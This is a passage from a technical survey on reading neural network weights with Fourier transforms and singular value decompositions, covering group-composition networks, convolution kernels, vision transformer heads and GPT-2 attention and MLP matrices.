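A network that uses only the magnitudes of an input's Fourier coefficients gives the same output for every shifted copy of that input. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, proved a converse that holds for any finite group. Their theorem concerns networks with complex weights, in which each unit has a d × d matrix of weights W(g) for every group element g. It has three conditions:

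1. The output stays the same when any group element acts on the input, and acting on the input is equivalent to acting inversely on the weights.
2. If two sets of weights have the same length in every unit and give the same function, they differ only by a unitary matrix in each unit. For a unit with d = 1, this is just a phase.
3. By varying the input, one can make each unit's weighted sum equal any d × d matrix.

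Under these conditions, every unit's weights have the form W(g) = Aρ(g)*, where A is a fixed matrix, ρ is an irreducible representation and * is the conjugate transpose. If the weights are also orthogonal and suitably scaled, the units together contain the whole Fourier transform of the group, up to one fixed matrix per unit.

The first condition means that acting on the weights with g leaves the function unchanged. The second implies that the new weights equal the old ones times some unitary matrix U(g). Acting with two elements in turn multiplies their matrices, so the matrices U(g) form a representation. The third condition makes this representation irreducible.

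Single neurons satisfy the second condition with several common activation functions, provided the function acts on the absolute value of the neuron's complex sum. For deep networks, the theorem covers only the first layer and requires orthogonal weights there, along with some technical conditions on the later layers. It doesn't cover real weights or waves confined to one part of an image, and whether it extends to attention is an open question.

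Exact Fourier weights, scaled so that the identity element has the identity matrix, also reveal the group's multiplication table. Multiplying the weights for g and h unit by unit gives the weights for gh. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues proved that choosing the nearest match still yields the correct table if the network is nearly invariant and its weights are nearly orthogonal. The tolerance shrinks as the group grows. With perfectly orthogonal weights, the near-invariance must guarantee that acting on a unit's weights changes them by less than

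√0.5 / (√|G| + 1),

apart from a unitary matrix. For a unit with d = 1, this is about 8% of the length of its weights in a group of six elements, but only 0.5% in a group of 120.

In the experiments, the network received pairs of signals related by an unknown group element and learned to give both the same output. It recovered the correct multiplication tables for S₃ and two commutative groups, and still did so in most of 20 runs with noise of about half a standard deviation. But its architecture already had the right number and sizes of representations, so it did not have to discover the group entirely from data.

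### Training on group composition

A network that composes two group elements is not invariant, because its answer must change when either input changes. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* therefore analyzes the training process. The paper's two-layer network works like Gromov's, with two input lists of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and an output list ξ in each neuron. While the outputs are small, training approximately increases

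Σ d · trace(ξ̂(ρ)* θ̂₂(ρ) θ̂₁(ρ)),

where the sum runs over the non-trivial representations and the lists keep a fixed length. No term joins two different representations, so they compete for a neuron's limited energy. The paper proves that, for almost every random start:

- all the neuron's energy ends up on one irreducible representation and its complex conjugate;
- the three coefficient matrices have rank one there;
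- each matrix is aligned with a product of the other two, so that ξ̂ is a positive multiple of θ̂₂θ̂₁, for example.

Mixtures of representations can also be stationary points of training, but they are saddle points, and training from a random start almost never converges to them. The alignment generalizes the phase condition in modular addition.

If the coefficient matrix for a real representation has rank one, the neuron's weights have the form pᵀρ(g)q, up to scale, for two fixed vectors p and q. An SVD of the matrix then has a single term, which gives p and q. As in convolutional layers, the symmetry determines the blocks and an SVD finds the directions inside them.

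An experiment with a non-commutative group of 21 elements matched the theorem. In each of the top 20 neurons, only one representation and its conjugate were active, and the second singular value of the coefficient matrices shrank towards zero relative to the first. However, the proof uses an approximate loss that is proven to stay close to the real one only for a finite time. The network also trains on the complete table, so the proof doesn't cover unseen pairs. For non-commutative groups, the evidence that the neurons together give the right answers is experimental.

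The representations a network learns depend on the set-up. For the permutations of four objects, the paper found that networks learned larger representations more often, because random initial weights give them more energy. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues proved that networks starting from vanishingly small weights learn one representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group.

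### Representations or cosets?

A neuron with a single representation can still take part in more than one algorithm. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons to compose the 120 permutations of five objects, a group called S₅. They proposed that it works in three steps:

1. The embeddings supply the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
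2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. The output weights compute the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) for each candidate c. The trace is largest when c = ab.

For modular addition, the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is a special case.

The weights were simple in the group's Fourier basis. The embeddings had rank 17 out of a possible 120, with 16 from the four-dimensional standard representation and 1 from the sign representation. The standard representation accounted for 93.0% of the embeddings' variance and the sign for 6.95%, and the traces of the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard representation's ρ(ab) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that matched ρ(a) and ρ(b) alone made no difference.

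In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. Their account uses subgroups, which are subsets of a group that are themselves groups, such as the 24 permutations in S₅ that leave the first object in place. A coset is the set of permutations made by applying each member of a subgroup and then one fixed permutation, such as all permutations that send the first object to third place. The researchers searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ for each neuron and found that the input to nearly every neuron was almost constant on the cosets of some subgroup. In their account, a neuron's two inputs cancel when the product ab lies in a particular coset, and the network combines many such signals to identify the answer.

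They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where it only means multiplying 1s and −1s. They also argued that the match between logits and traces fits both accounts. For the standard representation, for example, the trace of ρ(g) is the number of objects that g leaves in place, minus one. The trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is therefore the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one, so a network that counts shared cosets would produce the same logits as one that multiplies matrices.

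Their more specific evidence was that output weights had an average correlation of 81% between neurons for the same coset, but almost none between neurons for different cosets of the same type, even though such neurons often used the same representation. As their account predicts, the loss also fell when they replaced ReLU with the absolute value. This second result is less specific to cosets, because He and colleagues' addition network also kept its accuracy with the absolute value, and its modulus, 23, is prime, so it has no subgroups that could supply useful cosets.

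### Nine neurons that compose permutations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports a structure that accounts for both observations. In their account, a neuron's weights have the form pᵀρ(g)q, where q belongs to a finite set of vectors that the group only permutes. For S₃, the triangle's three corners form such a set.

The algorithm is easiest to follow for S₃. Give the corners three different values that add up to zero, such as 0, 0.87 and −0.87. These are the corners' components along p. There is one neuron for each pair of corners (i, j), nine in all, and it works as follows:

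1. The permutation b acts first and moves the object at corner i to some corner m. The neuron's weight for b is minus the value of m.
2. The permutation a moves an object to corner j from some corner n. The neuron's weight for a is the value of n.
3. The two weights cancel exactly when m = n, which means that ab moves the object at i to j. Otherwise, the neuron fires if their sum is positive.
4. The output weight for a candidate c is −1 if c moves the object at i to j, and 0.5 if it doesn't.

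Neurons that would count against the right answer do not fire, so every neuron that fires supports it. For any wrong answer c, three neurons can count against it, one for each starting corner. Their sums before the ReLU add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive and that neuron fires. The right answer therefore always has the highest logit.

Every list of weights in this network lies entirely in the standard representation and is also constant on cosets. Neither property determines how the neurons must combine. A neuron's weights could also lie in the standard representation without being constant on cosets, since for most choices of q the list pᵀρ(g)q has six different values. The 2026 training theorem doesn't rule out such choices.

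The structure also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. S₅ has two four-dimensional representations, and their networks learned the standard one far more often than the other, its product with the sign representation. The smallest set of vectors that the group permutes has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

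### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested each account by using it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Their program builds an idealized network that follows the proposed explanation exactly, and finds the margin between the correct answer's logit and the highest other logit. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right. Because the idealized network is symmetric, checking it takes only one input pair, so the calculation can be faster than trying every pair.

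Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on S₅. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for about half. In many of the failures, the vector p varied between neurons that should have shared it, or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. A program based on the coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues caution that this doesn't refute the account, because their translation of it into a program may have been too pessimistic.

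They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. Passing those tests therefore only weakly supports the account.

Wu and colleagues found that all the networks they examined had weights concentrated on single representations and constant on cosets, including the half whose computation they do not claim to understand. The right basis made the weights sparse in every network but did not show which algorithm each one used. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) still cites the dispute as a reminder that experts can disagree about what a model has learned.

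McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, approached the dispute through modular addition. A wave of frequency 11 on the integers modulo 66 repeats every six numbers, so a neuron with that frequency is constant on cosets. Modulo 67 there are no such cosets, but numbers six apart still get nearly equal weights. McCracken and colleagues call a run of such numbers an approximate coset. They proved that a first-layer ReLU neuron whose weights are waves of a single frequency fires on an approximate coset containing the right answer. The network can then find the answer by combining several frequencies, and a number of frequencies proportional to log n, where n is the modulus, is enough for a reasonable margin.

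This description covers networks that earlier work had treated as using different algorithms for addition. It also agrees with Stander and colleagues' account of cosets, but McCracken and colleagues tested it only on modular addition and conjecture that it extends to other groups.

### When the group is unknown

If the task has a complete table of inputs and answers, one can check whether its operation forms a group, which requires associativity, an identity element and inverses. The representations can then be computed from the table. Let P(g) be the permutation matrix that multiplies every element by g. Averaging P(g)MP(g)ᵀ over all g, where M is a random symmetric matrix, gives a matrix that commutes with every P(g), so barring coincidences its eigenvectors fall into irreducible blocks. For S₃, the blocks have sizes 1, 1, 2 and 2, and both blocks of size 2 belong to the standard representation.

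Without a table, one can still get clues about a network's representations from the singular values of its embedding. If the network treats all group elements alike, these come in sets of equal values whose sizes reflect the dimensions of the representations. The rank also helps, but it can be ambiguous. In S₅, for example, a rank of 17 fits the sign representation together with either of the two four-dimensional representations.

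An analyst who suspects a particular group can project the weights onto its representations and compare the energy shares with those after random relabelling. Larger representations hold more energy by chance, since a representation of dimension d holds an average share of d²/|G| in random weights. For the standard representation of S₅, that average is 13%, far below the 93% that Chughtai and colleagues found.

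One neuron is rarely enough to identify the group. If we place the six columns of the S₃ table around a ring, the top-left entry of the standard representation is a perfect wave of frequency 2, so a neuron that matches it could equally belong to a network that adds modulo 6. The bottom-right entry mixes two waves, with 22% of its energy at frequency 3 and the rest at frequency 1. Examining many neurons can therefore distinguish the two groups.

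Some operations don't form a single group over all their inputs. In multiplication modulo 6, for example, 2 has no inverse, because no multiple of 2 leaves a remainder of 1. But 2 and 4 form a small group of their own, in which 4 is the identity (4 × 2 leaves 2) and 2 is its own inverse (2 × 2 leaves 4). *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) examines transformers trained on multiplication modulo composite numbers like 6. The transformers appeared to divide the inputs into separate sets, and Fourier components defined within each set explained a substantial part of the learned representations and logits. A single transform over all the inputs would have assumed a symmetry that the task doesn't have.

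## Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Image networks have both ordered and unordered axes, so the basis that suits their weights depends on the axis. In a convolution kernel, the DFT suits the ordered axes, height and width, and the SVD suits the unordered channels.

### What the spectrum of a small kernel shows

The part of a kernel that connects one input channel to one output channel is a small grid of weights. The Fourier transform of a 3 × 3 grid has nine coefficients: one for the constant, and a cosine and a sine for each of four waves (horizontal, vertical and two diagonal). Each wave completes one cycle every three pixels along any axis on which it varies. A 7 × 7 kernel, the size used in the first layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, has a constant and 24 cosine and sine pairs, with up to three cycles per seven pixels along each axis.

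These waves describe the kernel exactly, but an image contains many others. To see how the layer responds to them, one pads the kernel with zeros to the size of the image before transforming it. The edge-detecting kernel (−1, 2, −1) shows why this matters. A three-point transform puts all its energy at one third of a cycle per pixel. The padded transform gives the response

2 − 2cos(2πf)

at f cycles per pixel. This is 3 at f = 1/3, but it rises to 4 at f = 1/2, where the input alternates from pixel to pixel. The three-point transform misses the peak because it contains no wave that fast.

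Padding a kernel to a 32 × 32 grid adds no information. Its nine weights determine all 1,024 coefficients, so the spectrum has to be smooth whatever the network has learned. A small kernel also can't isolate a narrow range of frequencies. The kernel (−1, 0, 1) responds most strongly at 1/4 cycle per pixel, but every frequency between 1/8 and 3/8 gets at least half the peak energy. That band covers half of the full range, which runs from 0 to 1/2. The seven-pixel kernel (1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1) narrows the band to 23% of the range. Applying (−1, 0, 1) three times in a row, with no nonlinear function in between, also covers seven pixels and gives a band of 30%. A network can therefore be selective for frequency even if none of its kernels is, and inspecting one layer at a time would not show this.

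The shuffling test described earlier fails on a three-point axis. All six orders of three points are rotations or reflections of a ring, so shuffling never changes the magnitudes in the spectrum. A better test shuffles all nine positions of the grid, using the same order for every kernel in the layer, which allows 362,880 orders.

Layers that move their kernel two pixels at a time need another adjustment because they commute only with shifts by an even number of pixels. Along each axis, they map two input frequencies, half a cycle per pixel apart, to the same output frequency. In two dimensions, each output frequency therefore combines four input frequencies, and the SVD at that frequency has to include all four along with the channels.

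### Factoring the channels alone

Researchers sometimes transform the channels but not the spatial axes. *Weight Banding* (2021) describes a uniform spatial pattern in the last convolutional layer of networks trained on ImageNet. The pattern stood out after the researchers used nonnegative matrix factorization to reduce each neuron's input channels to three factors, which they displayed as red, green and blue at each position in the kernel. This factorization resembles a truncated SVD, but its factors are nonnegative and need not be perpendicular.

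The newsletter Dynamically Typed reports that the horizontal bands appeared in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 but not in AlexNet, which lacks global average pooling (averaging each channel over the whole image). When the researchers rotated the input images by 90 degrees, the bands rotated too. They suspect that the bands preserve information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise lose. The bands were visible with the spatial axes in their natural order, so those axes needed no transform.

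### Rotated copies of one feature

Channels have no order by default, but training can give some of them an order. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020) describes families of units that detect transformed copies of the same feature, such as the same pattern at different angles. *Curve Detectors* covers the best-studied family, the curve detectors of InceptionV1, each of which prefers curves of one orientation. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers worked out the family's algorithm from the weights and built artificial curve neurons by hand. The artificial neurons responded much like the natural ones to synthetic curves across a range of radii and orientations.

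Suppose eight evenly spaced curve detectors in one layer feed eight in the next, and each weight depends only on the angle Δ between the two preferred orientations. If we sort both sets by orientation, the weights form a circulant matrix. With the weights 2cos Δ + cos 2Δ, for example, the first row is

3, 1.41, −1, −1.41, −1, −1.41, −1, 1.41.

A DFT over orientation shows only two frequencies. Frequency 1 has two singular values of 8, frequency 2 has two of 4, and the rest are zero. Without the sorting, the singular vectors would look like noise, as they did in Nguyen's multiplication network.

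An observer can order the units by showing the network synthetic curves and recording which orientation activates each unit most strongly. This order doesn't come from the weights, so the shuffling test remains fair.

Real kernels are more complicated because turning a feature also turns its weights in space. If one detector gets its input from curve fragments to its left and right, a copy turned by 90 degrees gets it from fragments above and below, so two weights with the same Δ can lie at different positions in the kernel. The weights at the centre avoid this problem, and so do weights summed over all positions, although positive and negative weights may then cancel. The pixel grid also limits the symmetry. A quarter turn maps a square kernel onto itself, but a turn of 45 degrees would move the corners of a 3 × 3 kernel to points between pixels. A network with eight orientations would therefore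 satisfy the symmetry only approximately, even if it treated them as equally as the grid allows.

### Why training can favour a few frequencies

Translation symmetry explains why a convolution doesn't mix waves of different frequencies, but not why a trained kernel should consist of only a few waves. Linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers, partly explain this. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares a fully connected network with one whose layers are all convolutions except for a fully connected output layer. Both networks can compute any weighted sum β·x of the input x, and only such sums. If a weighted sum can separate two classes, many choices of β will do so, and the architecture determines which one gradient descent approaches.

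For the fully connected network, it is the β with the smallest sum of squares that keeps every training example at a required distance from the boundary. Depth makes no difference. For a convolutional network with L layers, gradient descent approaches a stationary point of a different problem, which replaces the sum of squares with

Σ |β̂ₖ|^(2/L),

where β̂ₖ is the Fourier coefficient of β at frequency k. This favours a β built from few frequencies, and the preference grows stronger with depth.

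In a two-layer convolutional network, each |β̂ₖ| in the Fourier basis is the product of the magnitudes of one kernel coefficient and one output coefficient. The sum of the squares of these two magnitudes is at least 2|β̂ₖ|, and it equals 2|β̂ₖ| when the magnitudes are equal. Keeping the sum of squared weights small therefore keeps the sum of the |β̂ₖ| small. In a two-layer fully connected network, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is twice the length of β, which is the same in every orthonormal basis.

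Suppose a single training image contains two waves, with amplitudes 1 and 0.8, and the network must give the image a score of 1. The solution with the smallest sum of squares uses both waves, with weights of about 0.61 and 0.49, whose magnitudes add up to 1.10. Using only the first wave, with weight 1, reduces this sum to 1, so the convolutional network is biased toward that solution.

The theorem applies to single-channel networks with kernels as wide as the input and images that wrap around at the edges. It also assumes that training drives the loss to zero and that the direction of the weights converges. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) extends the idea to other linear networks whose layers are all diagonal in some fixed basis, whatever their weights. Training these networks produces a similar preference for few components in that basis. The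 paper's experiments show that fully connected and convolutional networks starting from the same β can follow different paths during training.

Practical kernels are much narrower than the image, which changes the result. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, calculated the smallest sum of squared weights that lets a two-layer linear network produce a given β. When the input has several channels, β is a table with a row for each of the D positions and a column for each channel.

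| Kernel width | What small weights favour |
|---|---|
| 1 | a small sum of the table's singular values, so low rank |
| D, the full input | few frequencies, each shared across channels |

The first result requires enough output channels to produce every possible table. At each extreme of kernel width, training favours structure that one of the two decompositions is good at finding. A kernel of width 1 can't distinguish frequencies because it only mixes channels, so the SVD is the natural description of the table. A full-width kernel can adjust every frequency separately, which makes the Fourier transform the natural choice.

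In between, there is no such simple rule. For a kernel (u₀, u₁) and a single input channel, the kernel's squared response at frequency k is proportional to 1 + α cos(2πk/D), where α = 2u₀u₁/(u₀² + u₁²). The smallest sum of squared weights is then

2√D · √( Σ |β̂ₖ|² / (1 + α cos(2πk/D)) ),

with α chosen to make it as small as possible. If α is positive, low frequencies are cheap, and if it is negative, high ones are. Neighbouring frequencies always cost nearly the same, so this favours a broad band over a few isolated waves. A 3 × 3 kernel is much closer to this case than to a full-width kernel, so a broad spectrum in such a kernel doesn't contradict the theory.

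Jagadeesan and colleagues also proved that the number of output channels makes no difference when the input has one channel. The result also held in experiments with small two-class sets of handwritten digits, including for networks with ReLU, which the proof doesn't cover.

### Which frequencies a kernel keeps

Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023), in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, worked out which waves survive. Their network has one full-size kernel followed by a fully connected layer, again without nonlinear functions. They begin with an SVD of a matrix computed from the data rather than the weights. Each row of this matrix is proportional to the average image of one class. Its right singular vectors are images that distinguish the classes, from broad differences to fine ones.

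Both convolutional and fully connected networks learn these distinctions one after another, starting with the largest singular value, and each is learned in a sudden step. But the convolutional network builds each distinction from only some of its frequencies. In the simplest case, where different distinctions share no frequencies, the kernel's squared coefficient |K̂ⱼ|² at frequency j grows at a rate proportional to

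|K̂ⱼ|² · |φ̂ⱼ| · (s − a).

Here φ is the singular vector of the distinction being learned, s is its singular value, and a is how strongly the network has learned it so far. Growth stops when a reaches s, so growth at one frequency limits growth at the others. Suppose φ has coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6 at two frequencies and the kernel starts with equal small coefficients. By the time the first squared coefficient has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown only 1,000-fold. The first frequency then has ten times as much energy as the second in the kernel, though it has less than twice as much in the data.

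The strongest frequencies in the singular vector win, whether they are high or low. When several distinctions share a frequency that won earlier, that frequency starts the next round with an advantage, so the first distinctions have a lasting influence on the kernel.

Pinson and colleagues compared a linear fully connected network with a linear convolutional one on small photographs of aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats. The rows of the fully connected network's first layer became mixtures of the data's singular vectors, while the convolutional kernel became a sparse mixture of those vectors' strongest frequencies. The two networks therefore needed different bases, even though they had learned the same distinctions. The fully connected network learned all the distinctions after about 18,000 samples and then began to overfit. The convolutional network took much longer but didn't overfit.

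They also trained deeper networks with four convolutional layers, 16 channels per layer and 8 × 8 kernels, which learned the distinctions in the same order with or without ReLU and pooling. The ReLU network reached a lower loss even though its final strengths for the distinctions were the same, so it must have learned something that class averages don't capture. This experiment supports the account of the order of learning, but it didn't test whether the deeper networks' kernels also kept only a few frequencies.

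### Singular vectors of flattened kernels

An SVD needs a matrix, and there are several ways to make one from a kernel with i input channels, o output channels and K × K positions, applied to an n × n image.

| Matrix | Size | Input direction | Output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position grouped with input | o × iK² | pattern in a patch | mix of channels |
| Position grouped with output | oK² × i | mix of channels | pattern in a patch |
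| One frequency at a time | o × i | mix of channels | mix of channels |
| Whole layer | on² × in² | pattern in the whole image | pattern in the whole image |

In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) use the flattened kernel rather than the whole-layer matrix. They argue that a convolution treats every patch separately and in the same way, so its directions should be patterns in a patch. They also consider the meaning of the whole-layer matrix's many singular values unclear. The second convolutional layer of the image classifier VGG-16 has about 3.2 million of them, compared with 64 for the flattened kernel. But if the convolution wraps around at the image edges, these are 64 values at each of 224 × 224 frequencies, so sorting them by frequency makes them easier to read.

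To support their choice, they compared ways of computing a score that other researchers had developed to predict a network's test accuracy from the singular values of its weights. Across three families of classifiers, the score predicted accuracy considerably better when they computed it from the flattened kernels. This is evidence that the singular values of the flattened kernels carry information about how well training went, but they could do so even if no individual singular vector stood for a feature.

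They then examined the vectors themselves by projecting every patch of each image onto the right singular vectors, multiplying by the singular values and averaging over the image. A vector counted as significant for a class if its average was unusually high in at least 75% of the class's images. In the second convolutional layer of a small digit classifier, ten vectors were significant for at least one digit, and the leading vector was significant for all ten digits. Another responded to black areas, most strongly just to the left of a white stroke.

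Davis Brown, one of the researchers, later commented online that the leading direction was systematically harder to interpret than the others. In VGG-16, it tended to respond to something like fur or hair, a texture common to many classes. Other singular directions were sometimes easier to interpret than single neurons.

Rotated copies of a feature make individual singular vectors less reliable. Suppose a layer contains eight edge detectors at evenly spaced angles. The detector at angle θ is cos θ times a horizontal edge filter plus sin θ times a vertical one. If these two filters are perpendicular and have length one, both singular values are 2. The SVD finds the plane containing the detectors but may return any two perpendicular filters in that plane. The left singular vectors, which have one entry per detector, are a cosine and a sine wave when the detectors are sorted by angle. Praggastis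 and colleagues assume that no two singular values are equal and report that this holds in practice. But a network that treats all orientations alike would produce many nearly equal singular values, which cause the same problem.

### Connecting singular vectors across layers

Meller and Berkouk (2023) use the same flattening in *Singular Value Representation* to follow singular vectors from one layer to the next. They draw a graph whose nodes, called spectral neurons, each represent one SVD term. In fully connected layers, the strength of a connection is the squared dot product between an output direction of one layer and an input direction of the next. In convolutional layers, this product is a K × K filter instead of a number, and the strength is the sum of the filter's squared entries.

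The graph can be tested against chance. Two random unit vectors in n dimensions have an average squared dot product of 1/n, and for large n the squared dot product is distributed approximately like a squared standard normal variable divided by n. In a layer with 40 neurons, for example, the average is 0.025, and about 15% of random pairs exceed 0.052. Meller and Berkouk derive a similar threshold for convolutions.

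In a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 40 neurons, the strongest connections after training joined terms with large singular values, while terms with small singular values seemed to be connected at random. Removing the terms with small singular values changed test accuracy by only about 1%.

They also found an unexpected chain in four versions of VGG trained on ImageNet, in which terms with high singular values connected strongly across consecutive deep layers. In VGG-16, the chain's activations traced the outline of the main object in a picture. To check this, they compared the first 100 terms with the output of a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, on 1,000 photographs. The leading term matched the filter's output significantly better than any other term.

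This seems to conflict with Brown's comment that the leading direction in VGG-16 responds to fur, but Brown relied partly on images optimized to activate the direction, whereas Meller and Berkouk measured its response to photographs. A direction that responds to fine contrast could produce both results, since fur has many small edges and an object's outline often has the strongest contrast in a picture. Neither study tested this explanation.

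Batch normalization rescales each channel to a standard mean and variance during training. In VGG networks trained with it, even the terms with the smallest singular values had significant connections between layers. In the second layer of one such network, each output channel clearly belonged to one of three blocks of singular vectors, two of which had negligible singular values. The channels in those two blocks contribute almost nothing and can be pruned, so the SVD identified unused channels without any input data.

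The graph leaves out two kinds of information. The first is the effect of the nonlinear functions. As Meller and Berkouk point out, the graph would look the same if each function acted on rotated neurons instead of the neurons themselves. The second is how each connecting filter treats different frequencies, because the graph includes only the filter's energy. The blurring kernel (1, 2, 1) and the edge detector (−1, 2, −1) both have energy 6, but the first passes the lowest frequencies and the second passes the highest. A DFT of the connecting filter would distinguish them.

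### Attention heads in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a token. Its first weight matrix is applied to the pixels of a patch, so its input axis is ordered and a two-dimensional DFT can be useful. A patch 14 pixels wide allows much finer distinctions between frequencies than a 3 × 3 kernel. The attention matrices act on the residual stream, so the SVD is the natural choice for them.

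For the QK matrix, the SVD turns the attention score between tokens x and y into a sum of terms

sᵢ (x·uᵢ)(y·vᵢ),

up to the usual scaling. Each term is a pair of patterns, one in the token that attends and one in the token it attends to. If uᵢ and vᵢ are similar, the term makes tokens attend to others like themselves, such as other patches of the same object. If they differ, it can link an object to its surroundings. An order reappears if one multiplies the matrix by the position embeddings on both sides, which gives a table of scores between positions. A DFT can then test whether those scores depend only on the distance between patches.

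*From Weights to Concepts* interprets the OV matrices of CLIP, which maps images and text into a shared space, and leaves QK matrices for future work. It covers the last four layers of a 24-layer model. Each layer has 16 heads and each head has 64 singular vectors, for 4,096 in all. The method, called SITH, maps each output direction into the shared space and approximates it by a positively weighted sum of a few text embeddings. It picks these one at a time from a pool of 1.35 million words and phrases, favouring those that resemble both the unexplained part of the direction and the phrases already chosen.

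The leading direction of one head in the second-to-last layer was approximated by five winter phrases, including "late december" and "winterwear". In another head, it was approximated by five phrases about red. Input directions can be matched to phrases in the same way, and one head appeared to map orange to purple and yellow to blue. Replacing the last layer's singular vectors with their approximations barely changed classification accuracy. The approximations were less accurate in earlier layers, perhaps because the model applies the map into the shared space only after its final layer.

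Two details affect how reliable these labels are. The SVD determines each pair of vectors only up to a shared change of sign, so a label describes one of two equally valid directions. Because the labels are positive sums of phrases, the opposite direction would get a different description. The method also uses some data, although the paper's title describes it as data-free, because it centres the directions using the average embedding of about 12 million images.

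The strongest test used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. A language model rated how closely each direction's phrases related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set the singular values of the related directions to zero.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random singular values removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
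| Whole heads removed, chosen by an earlier method | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Chosen singular values removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing randomly chosen singular vectors slightly lowered accuracy, so the labels clearly identified directions that matter for backgrounds. But the comparison included only singular vectors, so it doesn't show that they are better than other directions. A fairer control would randomly rotate each head's 64 output directions within the space they span, then label and remove them in the same way. Removing the labeled directions worked slightly better than removing whole heads, which suggests that much of the benefit may come from choosing the right heads.

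Other edits had smaller effects. Strengthening the directions most relevant to a task and weakening the rest raised accuracy by 1.0 points on flowers, 0.3 on aircraft and 0.8 on textures. Another edit was meant to make the model return safe content for unsafe queries. When the query was an unsafe caption, the share of searches that returned the right safe image in the top ten rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%, whereas a model trained for this purpose reached 46.3%.

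## Singular vectors in the attention and MLP weights of language models

The axes of a language model's attention and MLP weights have no natural order, so the SVD is the usual first choice for inspecting them. It also describes attention heads compactly. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head works in 64, so a head's QK or OV matrix has 589,824 entries but at most 64 SVD terms. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* recommends the SVD for transformers because their matrices are large and have low rank.

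Language models also have a built-in way to attach words to directions, because the unembedding matrix turns any direction in the residual stream into a score for every token. For CLIP's attention heads, *From Weights to Concepts* had to search a large pool of phrases instead.

### From a weight matrix to a list of words

The usual procedure has five steps. Vectors are rows here, so uᵢ reads and vᵢ writes.

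1. Form the matrix. For an attention head this is usually the OV product W_V W_O. For an MLP, take the input weights and the output weights separately, because a nonlinear function acts between them.
2. Compute the SVD, which gives terms sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.
3. Take the singular vector that lies in the residual stream and multiply it by the unembedding matrix W_U. For an OV matrix, vᵢᵀW_U gives one score per token.
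4. Read the tokens with the highest scores, then do the same for −vᵢ.
5. Subtract sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ from the matrix, run the model and measure how its output changes.

The token list predicts the term's effect on the output. If a head attends fully to a position whose normalized stream vector is x, term i adds sᵢ(x·uᵢ)vᵢ to the stream. If no later layer reacts to this addition, the logits change by sᵢ(x·uᵢ)vᵢᵀW_U, apart from the effect of the final normalization. For a read direction, the list instead shows which tokens' embeddings have the largest dot products with that direction, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

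### Readable directions in GPT-2

Beren Millidge and Sid Black, at the company Conjecture, popularized this procedure in 2022 with a study of GPT-2 models. In the later layers of the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, they judged about 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors readable. Many attention heads had a broad theme, and each singular vector covered a different aspect of it. One head in layer 22 had separate vectors for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The first singular vector was usually an exception, with the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other.

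As a control, they applied the procedure to random Gaussian matrices and found no themes. This shows that people don't see themes in every list of tokens. But as with CLIP, a fairer control would use random directions from the same head. If a head's output is mostly about writing, random directions from it might also produce lists about writing.

They labelled the MLP input weights of GPT-2 medium by hand, reading a list of tokens for each of 40 directions in each of the 24 layers. Labelling the 960 lists took about six hours. A direction counted as readable if roughly 70–80% of its tokens shared a theme, and lists with several clear themes did not count. The share of readable directions rose with depth. Within a layer, it was low for the first singular vector, highest for those in the middle and lower again for later ones.

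To cover more models, Millidge and Black then used GPT-3 to name the theme of each list, with a second prompt to check the answer. They did this for the first 30 directions in each MLP layer of GPT-2 small, medium and large. About 70–80% again counted as readable, and the share was again higher in later layers. But it was about the same for all 30 directions, including the first, which Millidge and Black called a major inconsistency with their own labels. Their prompt may explain part of the inconsistency. One of its worked examples was a list of very common words and punctuation marks, with the answer that most were prepositions. The first singular vector often produces such a list, so the example led GPT-3 to label it as readable.

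The lists also leave out much of each direction. When Millidge and Black turned a singular vector's top tokens back into a vector, its cosine similarity with the original was about 0.5, so it captured only about a quarter of the original's squared length. A list can therefore have an obvious theme even if most of the direction is unrelated to that theme.

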